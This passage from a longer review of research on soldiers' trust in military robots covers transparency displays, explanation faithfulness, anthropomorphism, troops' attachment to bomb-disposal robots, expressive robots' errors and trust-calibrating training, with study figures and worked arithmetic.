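| 2. Why | Red and green zones on the map for shelling, communications and terrain | An icon for the main motive behind its plan, such as saving time or resources |
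| 3. What it expects | Icons for its condition at the end of the route; fainter or stronger colour to mark uncertain zones | Predicted use of resources and time of arrival; halos around uncertain information |

Users had to learn how to read the early screen. A red shelling zone meant the enemy might shell the area, while a green one meant friendly units could provide fire support there.

The later screen also showed the robot's estimate of what the squad was doing. A robot's plan can follow sensibly from a wrong estimate. If it has misclassified a rest stop as an ambush, a soldier who can see the error knows why the robot is heading for cover.

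### Watching the squad robot

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested the early screen on 45 college students in three groups of 15. One group saw only the robot's status, another also saw the zones that explained its condition, and the third saw the full display with predictions and uncertainty. The students could not direct the robot. They watched it follow a fixed route in six scenarios and answered questions along the way, such as which of its resources had last fallen.

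The extra information did little to improve the students' understanding. On questions that every group had the information to answer, students averaged 78% with status only, 78% with reasons and 76% with the full display. On a wider set of questions, students with the full display did no better than those with reasons.

The results for trust were mixed. On a modified version of the Jian checklist, the average score rose from 57.2 to 60.7 among students who saw reasons, but fell from 54.6 to 52.7 among those who saw only status and from 61.5 to 60.1 among those who saw the full display. These changes differed across the groups by a margin that was just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), but follow-up comparisons between individual groups found no significant differences. Schaefer's percentage scale showed no such difference in how trust changed.

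Boyce and colleagues also asked the students which parts of the screen they had used or found useful. Of the 15 who had the full display, 12 named the icons for the robot's current status and 3 named the zones. Nobody named the predictions or the uncertainty markings. The predicted-status icons looked much like the current ones, and the researchers suggested making them more distinct. They regarded the experiment as a pilot because the groups were small.

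*Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* describes the next experiment, which had more encouraging results. Each participant used four displays in varying order: status only; status and reasons; status, reasons and predictions; and all three with uncertainty. People trusted the robot more and kept better track of the situation when the display included predictions. According to the 2018 review, the choice of display accounted for about 10% of the variation in trust ratings. Participants did not report a heavier workload with the fuller displays. Marking the uncertain information did not improve understanding further, and trust fell slightly, though the drop was not statistically significant.

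These experiments don't show what happens when the robot is wrong. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), most earlier research on transparency had used agents that made no mistakes. If a robot is flawless, any display that raises trust looks like an improvement.

*Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) reports an experiment that varied whether a robot made errors and how much of its reasoning it displayed, which gave four combinations. Participants watched a simulated squad cross a training course and also looked out for targets. The simulated soldiers always responded correctly to events, but in the error conditions the robot sometimes misread events and did the wrong thing. The simpler display showed the robot's action, the reason for it and the expected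 result, and the fuller one added the logic behind the decision. Because both displays gave a reason, the experiment did not test the effect of giving no explanation.

After an error, people rated the robot as less reliable even if it made no more mistakes, and the fuller display did not prevent this. Their ratings recovered slowly as the robot performed well, but their confidence in those ratings stayed low for the rest of the trials. They also found the error-prone robot less likeable, less intelligent and less safe. The fuller display raised trust only in the robot's ability to collect and filter information. Neither the errors nor the display affected people's target detection, workload or awareness of the situation.

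Some of this loss of trust is reasonable. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a robot beforehand and estimates its reliability with a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession:

estimated reliability = (correct actions + 1) ÷ (all actions + 2)

After ten correct actions out of ten, the estimate is 11 ÷ 12, or 92%. With one error in the ten, it is 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. Ten more correct actions raise it to 20 ÷ 22, or 91%, but the estimate for a robot with no errors in twenty actions is 21 ÷ 22, or 95%. A sensible observer's trust would therefore also drop at once and recover slowly. A display of the robot's reasoning should speed up the recovery only if it shows that the cause of the error has gone. The display in this experiment was part of the robot's normal operation, not an attempt to repair trust after an error.

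### Choosing between plans

People who only watch a robot have little chance to show whether their trust is well placed. In the Pentagon-funded IMPACT project, by contrast, a planning program recommended ways for a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles to defend a base, and an operator reviewed the plans and chose which to carry out.

Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell for people who supervise several uncrewed vehicles. The size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon it could arrive, and the icon's opacity shows how well it is equipped for the task. An operator could then see at a glance why the program had passed over the nearest vehicle, which might lack the right sensor, and avoid sending it by mistake.

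Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, compared three displays, with college students as operators. The simplest gave basic information about the plan the program recommended, another added the program's reasoning, and the fullest also gave predictions and their uncertainty. With the fullest display, the students were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. They also trusted the program more, took no longer to decide and did not report a higher workload.

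Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the test with a revised screen that separated uncertainty from the other predictions. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, operators again performed best with the display that gave the most information, this time including uncertainty. Their trust in the program's ability to analyse information rose without an increase in their reported workload, but they took longer to respond.

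The difference in tasks may explain why showing uncertainty helped in IMPACT but not with the squad robot. An operator choosing between plans can reject one that rests on doubtful information. The people watching the squad robot could not change its route, so they could not act on knowing that a hazard was uncertain.

Extra detail can also make decisions worse. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017) concerns complacency among people who work with an automated adviser. The adviser, a program called RoboLeader, recommended route changes to a person guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. Its messages came in three versions:

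- a recommendation to change route, with no reason
- a recommendation with a reason, such as dense fog ahead
- a recommendation with a reason and the age of the report, such as dense fog ahead, one hour

In the first of two experiments, participants had information about their original route but not about the alternative. When the message gave a reason, they were less likely to accept recommendations uncritically and chose better routes. When it also gave the age of the report, they did about as badly as people who saw no reason. The report's age was ambiguous because fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened.

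People reported more trust in RoboLeader with the two displays that led to worse decisions, so a laboratory that chose a display by trust ratings would have rejected the one that led to the best decisions.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the explanations no longer helped. Explanations are most useful when they tell people something they do not already know. Here they seemed to harm the performance of people prone to complacency and affected others less.

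### More trust, better judgement and better results

Transparency may lead people to trust the robot more, to get better at telling its good advice from its bad, or to do the task better. Reports often treat these three outcomes as one benefit, but the Army experiments support them to different degrees.

| Experiment | More trust? | Better judgement of good and bad advice? | Better performance? |
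|---|---|---|---|
| Squad robot, three groups of students | Mixed results | Not tested | No clear gain in understanding |
| Squad robot, four displays | Yes, with predictions | Not tested | Better understanding of the robot |
| Squad robot with errors | Only in how it gathered information | Not shown | No change in detecting targets |
| RoboLeader, reason added, one route known | No, less | Yes, less uncritical acceptance | Yes, better route choices |
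| IMPACT | Yes | Yes, in the test by Mercado and colleagues | Yes, in both tests |

IMPACT provides the best evidence that transparency can calibrate trust, although it measured reliance rather than trust itself. Judging the plans well was much of the task, so the gains in judgement and performance overlap. An infantry squad has to do much more than choose plans, and a soldier might judge the robot perfectly but miss an enemy because they were looking at the screen.

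Lyons also warned about experiments in which novices use a robot briefly. Someone who understands a machine well may see it and rely on it quite differently. The warning applies to much of the evidence from students. Soldiers with months of training might need fewer reasons on the screen, or might notice uncertainty markings that beginners ignore.

Later research broadly supports the effect on judgement. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency usually helps people accept correct automated advice and reject incorrect advice. But some studies found no benefit, and in others people became less accurate because the explanation made them more inclined to agree with the advice.

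The Army Research Laboratory later set a target for understanding instead of trust. In a project on combat vehicles, it aimed to improve crews' understanding of what autonomous systems were doing, and why, by at least 25%. A display can meet this target even if the crew concludes that the system is bad.

### Time, workload and uncertainty

Chen and colleagues expected fuller displays to increase workload because people would have more to read, but the later experiments mostly did not find this. The 2018 review describes one exception, a test in which people used an automated system to classify targets. Information about its uncertainty and the accuracy of its sensors improved their classifications and raised their trust, but it also slowed their decisions and increased their workload. A few extra seconds could matter a great deal to a crew under attack by a drone, though they hardly matter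 to someone planning tomorrow's patrol.

People who look at uncertainty information can also misread it. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, although it cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 1%. They suggest showing ranges or graphics instead of single numbers, and giving users special training. Wording can also influence a soldier's decision even when the number is accurate, because people tend to take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that military displays give the chance of success rather than the chance of failure.

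A single confidence figure seems to be of limited use. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that transparency helped people managing uncrewed vehicles use automated advice more accurately, but information about the automation's confidence did not. This makes sense if the figure doesn't show which recommendations are wrong. An operator who sees ten plans, each marked "80% confident", can expect about two to fail but can't tell which.

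Showing which piece of information is weak may help more. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which colours marked each source behind a recommendation as reliable (green), partly reliable (yellow) or poor (red). When the task became demanding, performance fell less among people who had the colours than among people who used the decision aid without them. Some displays of uncertainty can therefore still be useful under time pressure. A busy operator can see what to check from a red mark on an old weather report, but may not be able to from a halo around an icon.

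Another way to save time is to leave some of the explaining until after a mission. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) describes an experiment in which 66 people supervised uncrewed ground vehicles in a simulation and then went through one of three forms of training review. Designers could also let users choose what they see, which *Adaptable Automation Transparency* examines. Users can then cut clutter, but they may also switch off a warning they later need.

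### Explanations that persuade

All these methods assume that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led the machine to its decision. People often cannot tell whether it does. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) cites research in which even unfaithful explanations raised people's trust in AI, and other research in which trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the answer, and less on the quality of the reasoning.

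Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make this problem more serious because they can write a fluent justification for almost any answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how such justifications affect people who cannot check the answer themselves. The 125 participants, all high-school graduates, were each given eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry with an AI model's answers, four right and four wrong. They had to judge which answers were right, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

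The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the model's answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before it answers), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, and arguments both for and against it. The table gives the results. The share of wrong answers that people accepted was calculated from the published scores.

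| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Both made people accept more wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers far more. People who saw the trace made as many correct judgements as those who saw both sides. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points, and the differences in how often the groups accepted wrong answers could be due to chance.

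Which explanation is better also depends on how reliable the machine is. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from a machine that is right 90% of the time. The trace would lead to correct judgements in (0.90 × 76%) + (0.10 × 45%), or about 73% of cases. The arguments for and against would lead to (0.90 × 68%) + (0.10 × 53%), or about 66%. Out of 100 answers, people who saw both sides would accept about one fewer wrong answer but reject seven or eight more right ones. Showing both sides would be worth it only if accepting a wrong answer did about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might be true of a robot that identifies targets for attack, but is unlikely for one that chooses where to park.

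Some robots now also use language models to explain their actions. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compares two kinds of explanation for how a robot avoids obstacles, one covering only the obstacle and the other also covering the robot's navigation. Participants who were more satisfied with the explanations also trusted the robot more, with a correlation of 0.949.

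This close correlation does not show that good explanations create trust. People who liked the robot may have rated everything about it highly, and the two questionnaires may agree because they measure much the same thing. The correlation also does not show whether the satisfied users were better at noticing when the robot was about to hit something.

One way to keep a language model's explanation faithful is to limit the facts it can use. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) combines a language model with an ontology, a structured record of objects, events and the relations between them. The ontology supplies the facts and the language model turns them into readable sentences. In a test with an industrial robot, this made the explanations clearer and shorter without losing their meaning. The researchers left the effect on users'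 trust for future experiments. The method also cannot correct the robot's perception errors, so a robot that records a rock as a mine will explain, clearly and faithfully to its records, that it is avoiding a mine.

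## Robots that look or act like people and animals

Soldiers have grown fond of some robots that nobody designed to be likeable. In 2013, American soldiers and Marines held a funeral at Camp Taji, north of Baghdad, for a bomb-disposal robot called Boomer. It had helped the team find and disarm explosives for years before a roadside bomb blew it apart. *Requiem for a War Robot* (González, 2022) describes a bugler playing "Taps", a 21-gun salute, and the Bronze Star and Purple Heart that the troops gave the robot.

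Boomer, a remote-controlled vehicle weighing just over 30 pounds, did not look like a person or an animal. González compares it to a cross between a film-camera dolly and a toy truck. A Marine told González about another robot, nicknamed Johnny 5, which had survived so many bombs that its unit drew tattoos on it with marker pens. When a bomb finally destroyed it, the story goes, each team member took home a tattooed part.

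Other teams hated their robots. A second Marine described one that sped up, swerved and stopped for no apparent reason, and often drove itself into a ditch beside a suspected bomb. His team eventually steered it over a bomb's pressure plate on purpose and "blew the stupid bastard to pieces".

In these stories, the soldiers' feelings roughly matched how well each robot worked. They mourned the robots that had protected them and destroyed the one that had put them in danger. A robot designed to be likeable could win the same affection even if it had not worked well.

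### What bomb-disposal teams told Julie Carpenter

Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 bomb-disposal personnel, 22 men and one woman, from every branch of the US military for her doctorate at the University of Washington. Armstrong reports in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* that all of them defined a robot as a mechanical tool. Many still named theirs, usually after a celebrity or a current wife or girlfriend, and some painted the name on the side. When they lost a robot to a bomb, they were angry at first about losing expensive equipment, but some added "poor little guy" or mentioned holding a funeral.

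Some operators felt that the robot was an extension of themselves, which differs from treating it as a pet. Soldiers could tell who was driving a robot from the way it moved, and mechanical faults frustrated operators partly because the faults reflected badly on them. When a person steers a robot the whole time, trusting the robot partly means trusting the driver. An autonomous robot would remove that reason for trust.

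The interviewees said that the risk of losing a robot did not affect whether they sent it into danger. Carpenter was less sure, telling Armstrong that "if you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making". Interviews cannot settle the question, because people may not notice a slight reluctance in themselves, and a bomb-disposal specialist who admitted to hesitating would be confessing a serious professional failing. But these soldiers kept sending their robots towards bombs, so any reluctance cannot have been very strong. Carpenter's main concern was the next generation of robots, which she expected to look more like people and animals.

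### Why people humanise machines

Attributing human traits to a machine is called anthropomorphism. Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, explains it using a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, which identifies three influences:

- People know far more about other people than about machines, so they use human behaviour as a model for what a machine will do.
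- They want to understand and control their surroundings, and a human motive is a convenient explanation for puzzling behaviour.
- They may treat a machine as company when they lack human contact.

The team that called its erratic robot "obnoxious" may have been trying to explain its puzzling behaviour. A display that explains what a robot is doing might therefore make soldiers less inclined to humanise it. For example, a soldier who can see that the robot stopped because it lost its radio signal does not need to explain the stop by imagining that the robot is stubborn.

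Johnson expects soldiers to be especially prone to anthropomorphism because their survival depends on a close-knit team and because AI is hard to understand. There is little direct evidence for this. Few unclassified studies cover soldiers, so Johnson relies mainly on civilian research and calls much of his discussion speculative.

Designers can encourage the tendency on purpose. They do so partly because they expect people to accept a humanlike machine more readily and cooperate with it better. The table shows how common design cues might affect trust and how each could mislead a soldier.

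| Cue | How it might raise trust | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | A doglike body evokes existing feelings about dogs | The soldier may expect a dog's abilities as well |
| Face and gestures | Eye contact and nods suggest attention | The robot may nod at an order it has misheard |
| Voice | Fluent speech suggests understanding | A robot can speak well and navigate badly |
| Name or rank | The robot seems to be an individual with a place in the team | Loyalty to the robot may outlast its usefulness |
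| Politeness | Waiting its turn makes the robot seem cooperative | A polite robot can still give bad advice |

Psychologists disagree about why such cues should work. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* summarises two explanations. The first is that people are best suited to dealing with other people, so they prefer machines that behave like people. The second is that social cues trigger the mental shortcuts people use with each other, which may lead them to expect humanlike abilities from the machine. If the second explanation is right, the cues raise trust by giving people a false belief about what the machine can do.

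### Faces, ranks and helpful remarks

A face also evokes stereotypes. *Anthropomorphic Interfaces on Automation Trust, Dependence, and Performance* (Pak, 2015) describes an Air Force-funded experiment in which younger and older adults rated their trust in an imaginary phone app for managing diabetes. A simulated health-care provider, who appeared young or old and male or female, gave the app's advice. The researchers also varied the app's past reliability.

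People's trust depended mainly on the app's reliability, but the adviser's appearance also mattered when the app performed poorly. People trusted a young-looking man more than a young-looking woman only when the app was 45% reliable, and an older-looking man more than an older-looking woman only at the medium reliability of 70%.

Pak's project aimed to help people rely on automation when, and only when, they should. The report conflicts with this aim when it recommends a young male adviser for cases where it is crucial that users keep a high level of trust in imperfect automation. Trust should fall sharply when an app is wrong more than half the time, and a face that limits the drop makes users' trust less accurate.

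Military rank is an even simpler cue. In Gall and Stanton's (2024) *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, 31 people played a simplified air-traffic control game with artificial teammates. The teammates looked human or machinelike and had one, two or three stars, marking them as the player's subordinate, equal or superior. The study measured trust by whether players accepted a teammate's recommendation. Players trusted low-ranking humanlike teammates more, and blamed them less when a shared task failed. Perhaps people find it easier to take advice from a subordinate because they remain in charge. The reduced blame may matter as much to an army as the added trust, since a crew that excuses a robot's mistakes is less likely to report its faults.

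People's response to a machine can also depend on what it says about itself. *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust* reports an experiment in which people's trust in an agent and empathy for it rose more when the agent told them it had helped them than when it gave no help. Giving agents different colours did not make people see them as distinct individuals. Boomer and Johnny 5 seemed like individuals to their teams because of the history the teams shared with them, which a manufacturer cannot supply with paint.

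Many superficial humanlike cues have no effect. *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, by Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, found that such cues neither made people perceive humanness nor improved their trust. Results like these may help explain why a robot's attributes had such inconsistent effects in Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis. "Human likeness" covers features as different as a cartoon face and the ability to hold a conversation, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect.

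### Humanlike advisers whose advice gets worse

Human likeness may affect how trust changes over time more than it affects initial trust. In the three experiments in *Almost Human*, people received advice from a computer, an avatar (an on-screen character) or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. People's trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike.

The researchers call this "trust resilience". It is an advantage if the adviser has had a brief run of bad luck and will soon perform well again, but the advice in these experiments really was deteriorating. In that situation, more resilient trust can be less well calibrated. Suppose an adviser's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. A user who now expects the computer to be right 65% of the time is nearly correct, while one who still expects the avatar to be right 80% of the time overestimates its accuracy by 20 percentage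 points.

Another experiment found that human likeness lowered trust. In *A Little Anthropomorphism Goes a Long Way* (2017), de Visser and colleagues asked 84 men to identify patterns with advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Some of the men first received oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding and trust between people, and the others a placebo. The researchers reasoned that if oxytocin changed how much someone trusted a machine, the person was probably responding to it socially.

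The men who received the placebo trusted the aids and followed their advice less as the aids became more humanlike. Oxytocin made little difference to trust in the computer or the human, but it raised trust in the avatar, which fell between them in human likeness. The computer may have had too few social cues for the hormone to act on.

These findings can be reconciled with *Almost Human*. People may expect a computer to be nearly perfect, and so trust it highly at first but much less after it makes errors. They may expect a humanlike adviser to make mistakes, and so trust it less at first but forgive it more. If so, people could trust the plain computer more in a test where the machine is reliable, and the avatar more in a test where it fails. Neither result would show which design led people to make better decisions.

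Most of the men in the oxytocin experiment will never work with a robot in combat, and the task did not put them in danger. Experiments with higher imagined stakes also show a limited effect on trust. For example, people making simulated decisions to kill trusted the most humanlike virtual robot only modestly more than the least humanlike one.

### A preference for the robot dog

The Army already has two reconnaissance robots, a tracked vehicle and a four-legged robot called Spot that resembles a dog. *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) reports a test of which one people prefer when they have no time to think. The test measures an implicit attitude, a liking or aversion that researchers infer from reaction times.

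In the study, 113 undergraduates with an average age of just under 19 sorted pictures of the two robots, along with positive and negative words, as quickly as they could. In some rounds they gave one response to Spot and positive words, and another to the tracked vehicle and negative words. Other rounds reversed the pairings. Someone who associates Spot with good things should find the first arrangement easier and respond faster.

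The students took an average of 877 milliseconds to respond when Spot was paired with positive words and 939 milliseconds when it was paired with negative ones. The difference was statistically significant but modest (*d* = 0.34). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of the students leaned towards Spot and 37% towards the tracked vehicle.

Before the test, the students also filled in two questionnaires about robots. Their answers were almost unrelated to their reaction-time scores, with correlations of 0.05 and −0.09. The researchers took this as a sign that reaction times reveal attitudes that self-reports miss.

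A simpler explanation is that the two methods measured different things. The questionnaires covered robots in general, with statements such as "I would feel paranoid talking to a robot", while the reaction-time test compared two particular robots. Someone can dislike all robots and still prefer the one that looks like a dog. To find out whether people's implicit and stated attitudes differ, researchers would have to ask them directly which of the two robots they liked more.

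The test also measured liking, which is different from trust. A student may like Spot and still doubt that it can cross a ploughed field unseen. The researchers suggest that the preference may come from a general fondness for dogs, and they recommend testing soldiers and checking whether the scores predict reliance. Until someone does this, an army that used such a test to choose a robot might pick the most likeable one.

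### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

The most detailed evidence on how people react to an expressive robot's errors comes from Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. The US Air Force's research office funded the study, and two of the researchers work at the Air Force Academy. Fifty men each held conversations with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. For half the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening, while for the other half it used the same words but stayed motionless. A hidden operator controlled both versions from a script.

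Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the sessions of about two and a half hours. In each of three rounds, a man chatted with Pepper for four minutes and then did two tasks. He chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. He also ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's criticism and could then revise the ranking. The researchers measured Pepper's influence by how often he changed a decision to match its suggestion.

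Pepper behaved well in the first two rounds. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted the man and asked him to repeat himself. Its influence fell by more than half, and the men reported much less trust in both versions, despite Pepper's charm.

Errors reduced the influence of both versions of the robot. Men whose trust in the expressive robot fell further also tended to follow its suggestions less, but for the motionless robot, trust and behaviour were only loosely linked.

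Brain activity suggests why. The men wore forehead sensors that tracked oxygen levels in the front of the brain. When the expressive robot made a mistake, activity rose in regions that people use to detect broken norms and work out what others intend. The researchers did not find this pattern with the motionless robot. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, conclude that people saw the motionless robot's errors as malfunctions and the expressive robot's as bad behaviour.

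The team also measured oxytocin in saliva. When the expressive robot made errors, men with higher levels of the hormone trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. This was surprising because a dose of oxytocin had raised trust in an avatar in the experiment with 84 men. Both results would make sense if the hormone makes people more alert to social cues, both good and bad. The experiments also differed in that one gave men the hormone in advance, while the other measured what their own bodies produced.

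Krueger described the chain from brain activity to oxytocin, trust and behaviour as exploratory, and the sample is small for such a complicated result. With 25 men in each group, and each man counted once, the difference between a correlation of 0.5 in one group and zero in the other would not be statistically significant. The errors also always came last in the main sessions, when the men may have been tired or bored. Further analyses that varied the order found small effects in the same direction.

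The results are harder to apply to a patrol. The participants were all young men who risked nothing, and their task, ranking paintings by preference, had no correct answer. Pepper's mistakes were also mostly bad manners and bad arguments, and a soldier might not feel personally let down by a robot that is polite but fails to detect a mine.

For trust to be well calibrated, people should trust a robot less and follow it less when it starts giving illogical advice. An expressive robot that makes people act on their doubts could therefore be safer than a plain one that they doubt but obey. But people may also keep rejecting the expressive robot's advice after the fault has been fixed, or reject good advice because the robot interrupted them. Ayaz and colleagues present the reaction to the expressive robot as a drawback, which it is for a company that wants customers to keep using its robot.

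### Robots that people want to protect

People can also value a robot too much to risk using it. At the Air Force Academy, James Wen, Mark Billinghurst of the University of South Australia, and others studied whether people hesitate to risk a humanised robot (Wen, Stewart and colleagues, *He who hesitates is lost (...in thoughts over a robot)*, 2018). Participants carried out simulated tasks with a robot that the researchers had either personified or left as a machine.

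Teams with the personified robot were 12% less likely to put it at risk of destruction, according to the University of South Australia (2019). They paid more attention to the robot's health and to whether it might be "killed". The 12% could be a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. If the other teams risked their robot 50 times out of 100, teams with a personified robot would have risked theirs 44 times under the first reading and 38 times under the second.

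The teams that held their robot back achieved about as much overall as the others, but they worked harder and took more personal risks to do it. An army that looked only at whether teams completed the mission would therefore have missed the problem. The experiment shows a change in priorities, but it does not show that soldiers would endanger themselves for a robot, because taking a risk is much easier in a simulation than in a minefield.

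Carpenter's interviewees, who faced real bombs, said that attachment did not change their decisions. Simple arithmetic suggests how both findings could be true. Suppose a soldier and a robot can do a job equally well. Sending the robot is the better choice when

(chance that the soldier dies) × (cost of a death) > (chance of losing the robot) × (cost of the robot).

A soldier who approaches a suspected bomb might have a 1% chance of dying, while a robot sent instead might have a 20% chance of being destroyed. Sending the robot makes sense if a death is more than 20 times as bad as losing the robot, and nobody would dispute that it is. If the soldier is so attached to the robot that losing it feels ten times worse, a death would have to be more than 200 times as bad as losing a robot the soldier had no attachment to, and the soldier would still send it.

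Suppose the job is to look inside a building that seems empty, where the soldier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying and the robot has a 5% chance of being destroyed. The threshold is 500 without the attachment and 5,000 with it, so the choice is less obvious. Attachment should therefore matter most where the danger to people seems slight, but soldiers can be badly wrong about which buildings are empty.

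Belonging to the same team may create some of this protectiveness even without human features. *Our Robots, Our Team*, a study with 81 participants, found that a robot's human likeness affected how much people favoured robots on their own side. The study covered only brief encounters, and its author thought machinelike robots might inspire stronger loyalty over time. The funeral for Boomer is consistent with that idea.

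### Arguments against human shape

In *Military robots should not look like a humans*, Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023) argue that a human shape defeats the main purpose of military robots, which is to reduce deaths. Soldiers may become attached to a humanlike robot, so they may hesitate to sacrifice it to save people, or may risk lives to rescue it. In a rushed fight at a distance, they may also be unable to tell the robot from a person.

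The law also limits what a military robot may look like. Mamak and Kowalczewska treat a humanlike robot as military equipment, which needs the markings of the side that uses it. Making it resemble a civilian, a wounded person or a medic would be perfidy, a war crime that involves abusing the protection the law gives such people. Making it resemble a soldier could be a lawful trick, but Mamak and Kowalczewska warn that this might make it harder for both sides to tell people from machines.

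The main argument for a human shape is that stairs, doors and equipment suit human bodies, so a robot with legs and hands could use them as they are. Mamak and Kowalczewska acknowledge this advantage. An army could keep it by giving a robot legs and hands but no face or skin. The robot would then be less likely to be mistaken for a person at close range, though perhaps not through a thermal sight.

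Soldiers' attachment to robots is a weaker reason to avoid human shapes than the risk of mistaken identity, which depends directly on what soldiers can see. Soldiers bonded with a robot called Boomer even though it had wheels and a camera pole, so avoiding a human shape does not prevent attachment. Training soldiers to treat robots as expendable might do more to prevent it than changing the robots' shape.

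### Looks and communication

The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), issued by the office of Mica Endsley, then the service's chief scientist, warns against human likeness for a different reason. It advises designers to avoid lifelike avatars, facial expressions and gestures because they can lead people "to over-estimate the system's capabilities", and gives a glib conversational interface as an example. When people discover that the machine is less able than they thought, they lose trust that is hard to win back.

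The experiments only partly support the warning that overtrust will be followed by undertrust. Pepper's errors reduced trust whether or not the robot was expressive, and *Almost Human* found that as advice worsened, trust lasted longer in more humanlike advisers. Neither experiment directly tested whether people had overestimated the machine's abilities at the start. Such overestimation is still a plausible cause of the sequence, particularly now that language models let a robot with poor sensors converse very well.

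Four years later, the next chief scientist seemed to take the opposite view. In *Autonomous Horizons*, Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues (2019) list the lack of natural communication between people and machines, including tone of voice, facial expression and body language, as one of the barriers to trust. They argue that without these cues, a team exchanges information more slowly and loses the nuances that experienced human teams rely on.

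The two reports are compatible if a cue is judged by the information it gives the soldier. A robot that turns its head towards the spot it is about to inspect gives useful information faster than a line of text would, whereas a permanent smile gives none. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* makes much the same distinction in its title.

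Human likeness can help when soldiers refuse to use a good robot. An expressive Pepper robot held people's attention better than a motionless one, and a soldier who ignores a robot will never learn what it can do. But the Army's drone operators would have learned whether their automatic landing function was safe by watching it land a few hundred times, and a likeable face would not have helped them judge that.

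Part of Pak's project examined whether a robot's emotional facial expressions could help people calibrate their trust, beginning with how much attention such expressions demand. Engineers could make an expression work like a warning light by linking it to the robot's condition, so that the face looked worried whenever the sensor data was poor. Soldiers would then have a reason to trust the face, as long as nobody programmed it to look calm to keep up morale.

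## Briefing, training and conditioning the soldier

An armed force that cannot change a robot can still change what its soldiers expect of it. The most open method is to tell soldiers what the robot can and cannot do, and then let them practise with it. A trainer can also choose whose opinion of the robot soldiers hear first, have the robot make friendly conversation before the work starts, or repeatedly show its picture beside pleasant things. These last three methods can change how soldiers feel about the robot without teaching them how well it works.

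Researchers have tried very little of this on soldiers who work with robots. The table starts with the more open methods.

| Method | What the trainer does | Who has taken part |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing and practice | Explains the robot's limits and lets soldiers use it | Soldiers, in Army exercises, but with no published trust scores |
| Virtual training | Has soldiers teach the robot's software in a game | A proposal, with one inconclusive experiment |
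| Priming | Gives cues beforehand that raise or lower expectations | People from a university |
| Social cueing | Has the robot talk like a teammate | 66 people whose background the researchers do not give |
| Evaluative conditioning | Pairs a thing with pleasant or unpleasant things | Students and other adults, with cartoons and faces instead of robots |
| Operant conditioning | Rewards a response until it becomes automatic | Army recruits, in rifle training without robots |

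### Briefings and practice that includes failures

A good briefing covers both what a robot does well and where it fails. In *The More You Know*, Kraus (2019) argues that drivers of automated cars have to learn the system's capabilities and shortcomings both before and while they use it. An instructor could tell soldiers how often a detector's alerts are correct in the area they are about to patrol, and how often it is correct there when it gives no alert, instead of calling the detector "90% accurate".

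Practice can teach the same lesson, but only if the robot fails while soldiers are using it. If a robot succeeds with probability *r* on each run, then

chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs = 1 − *r*ⁿ.

The more reliable a robot is, the more training runs soldiers are likely to need before they see how it fails. If it works 90% of the time, about one squad in three would see no failures in a ten-run exercise, and a squad would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If it works 99% of the time, the squad would need 299 runs.

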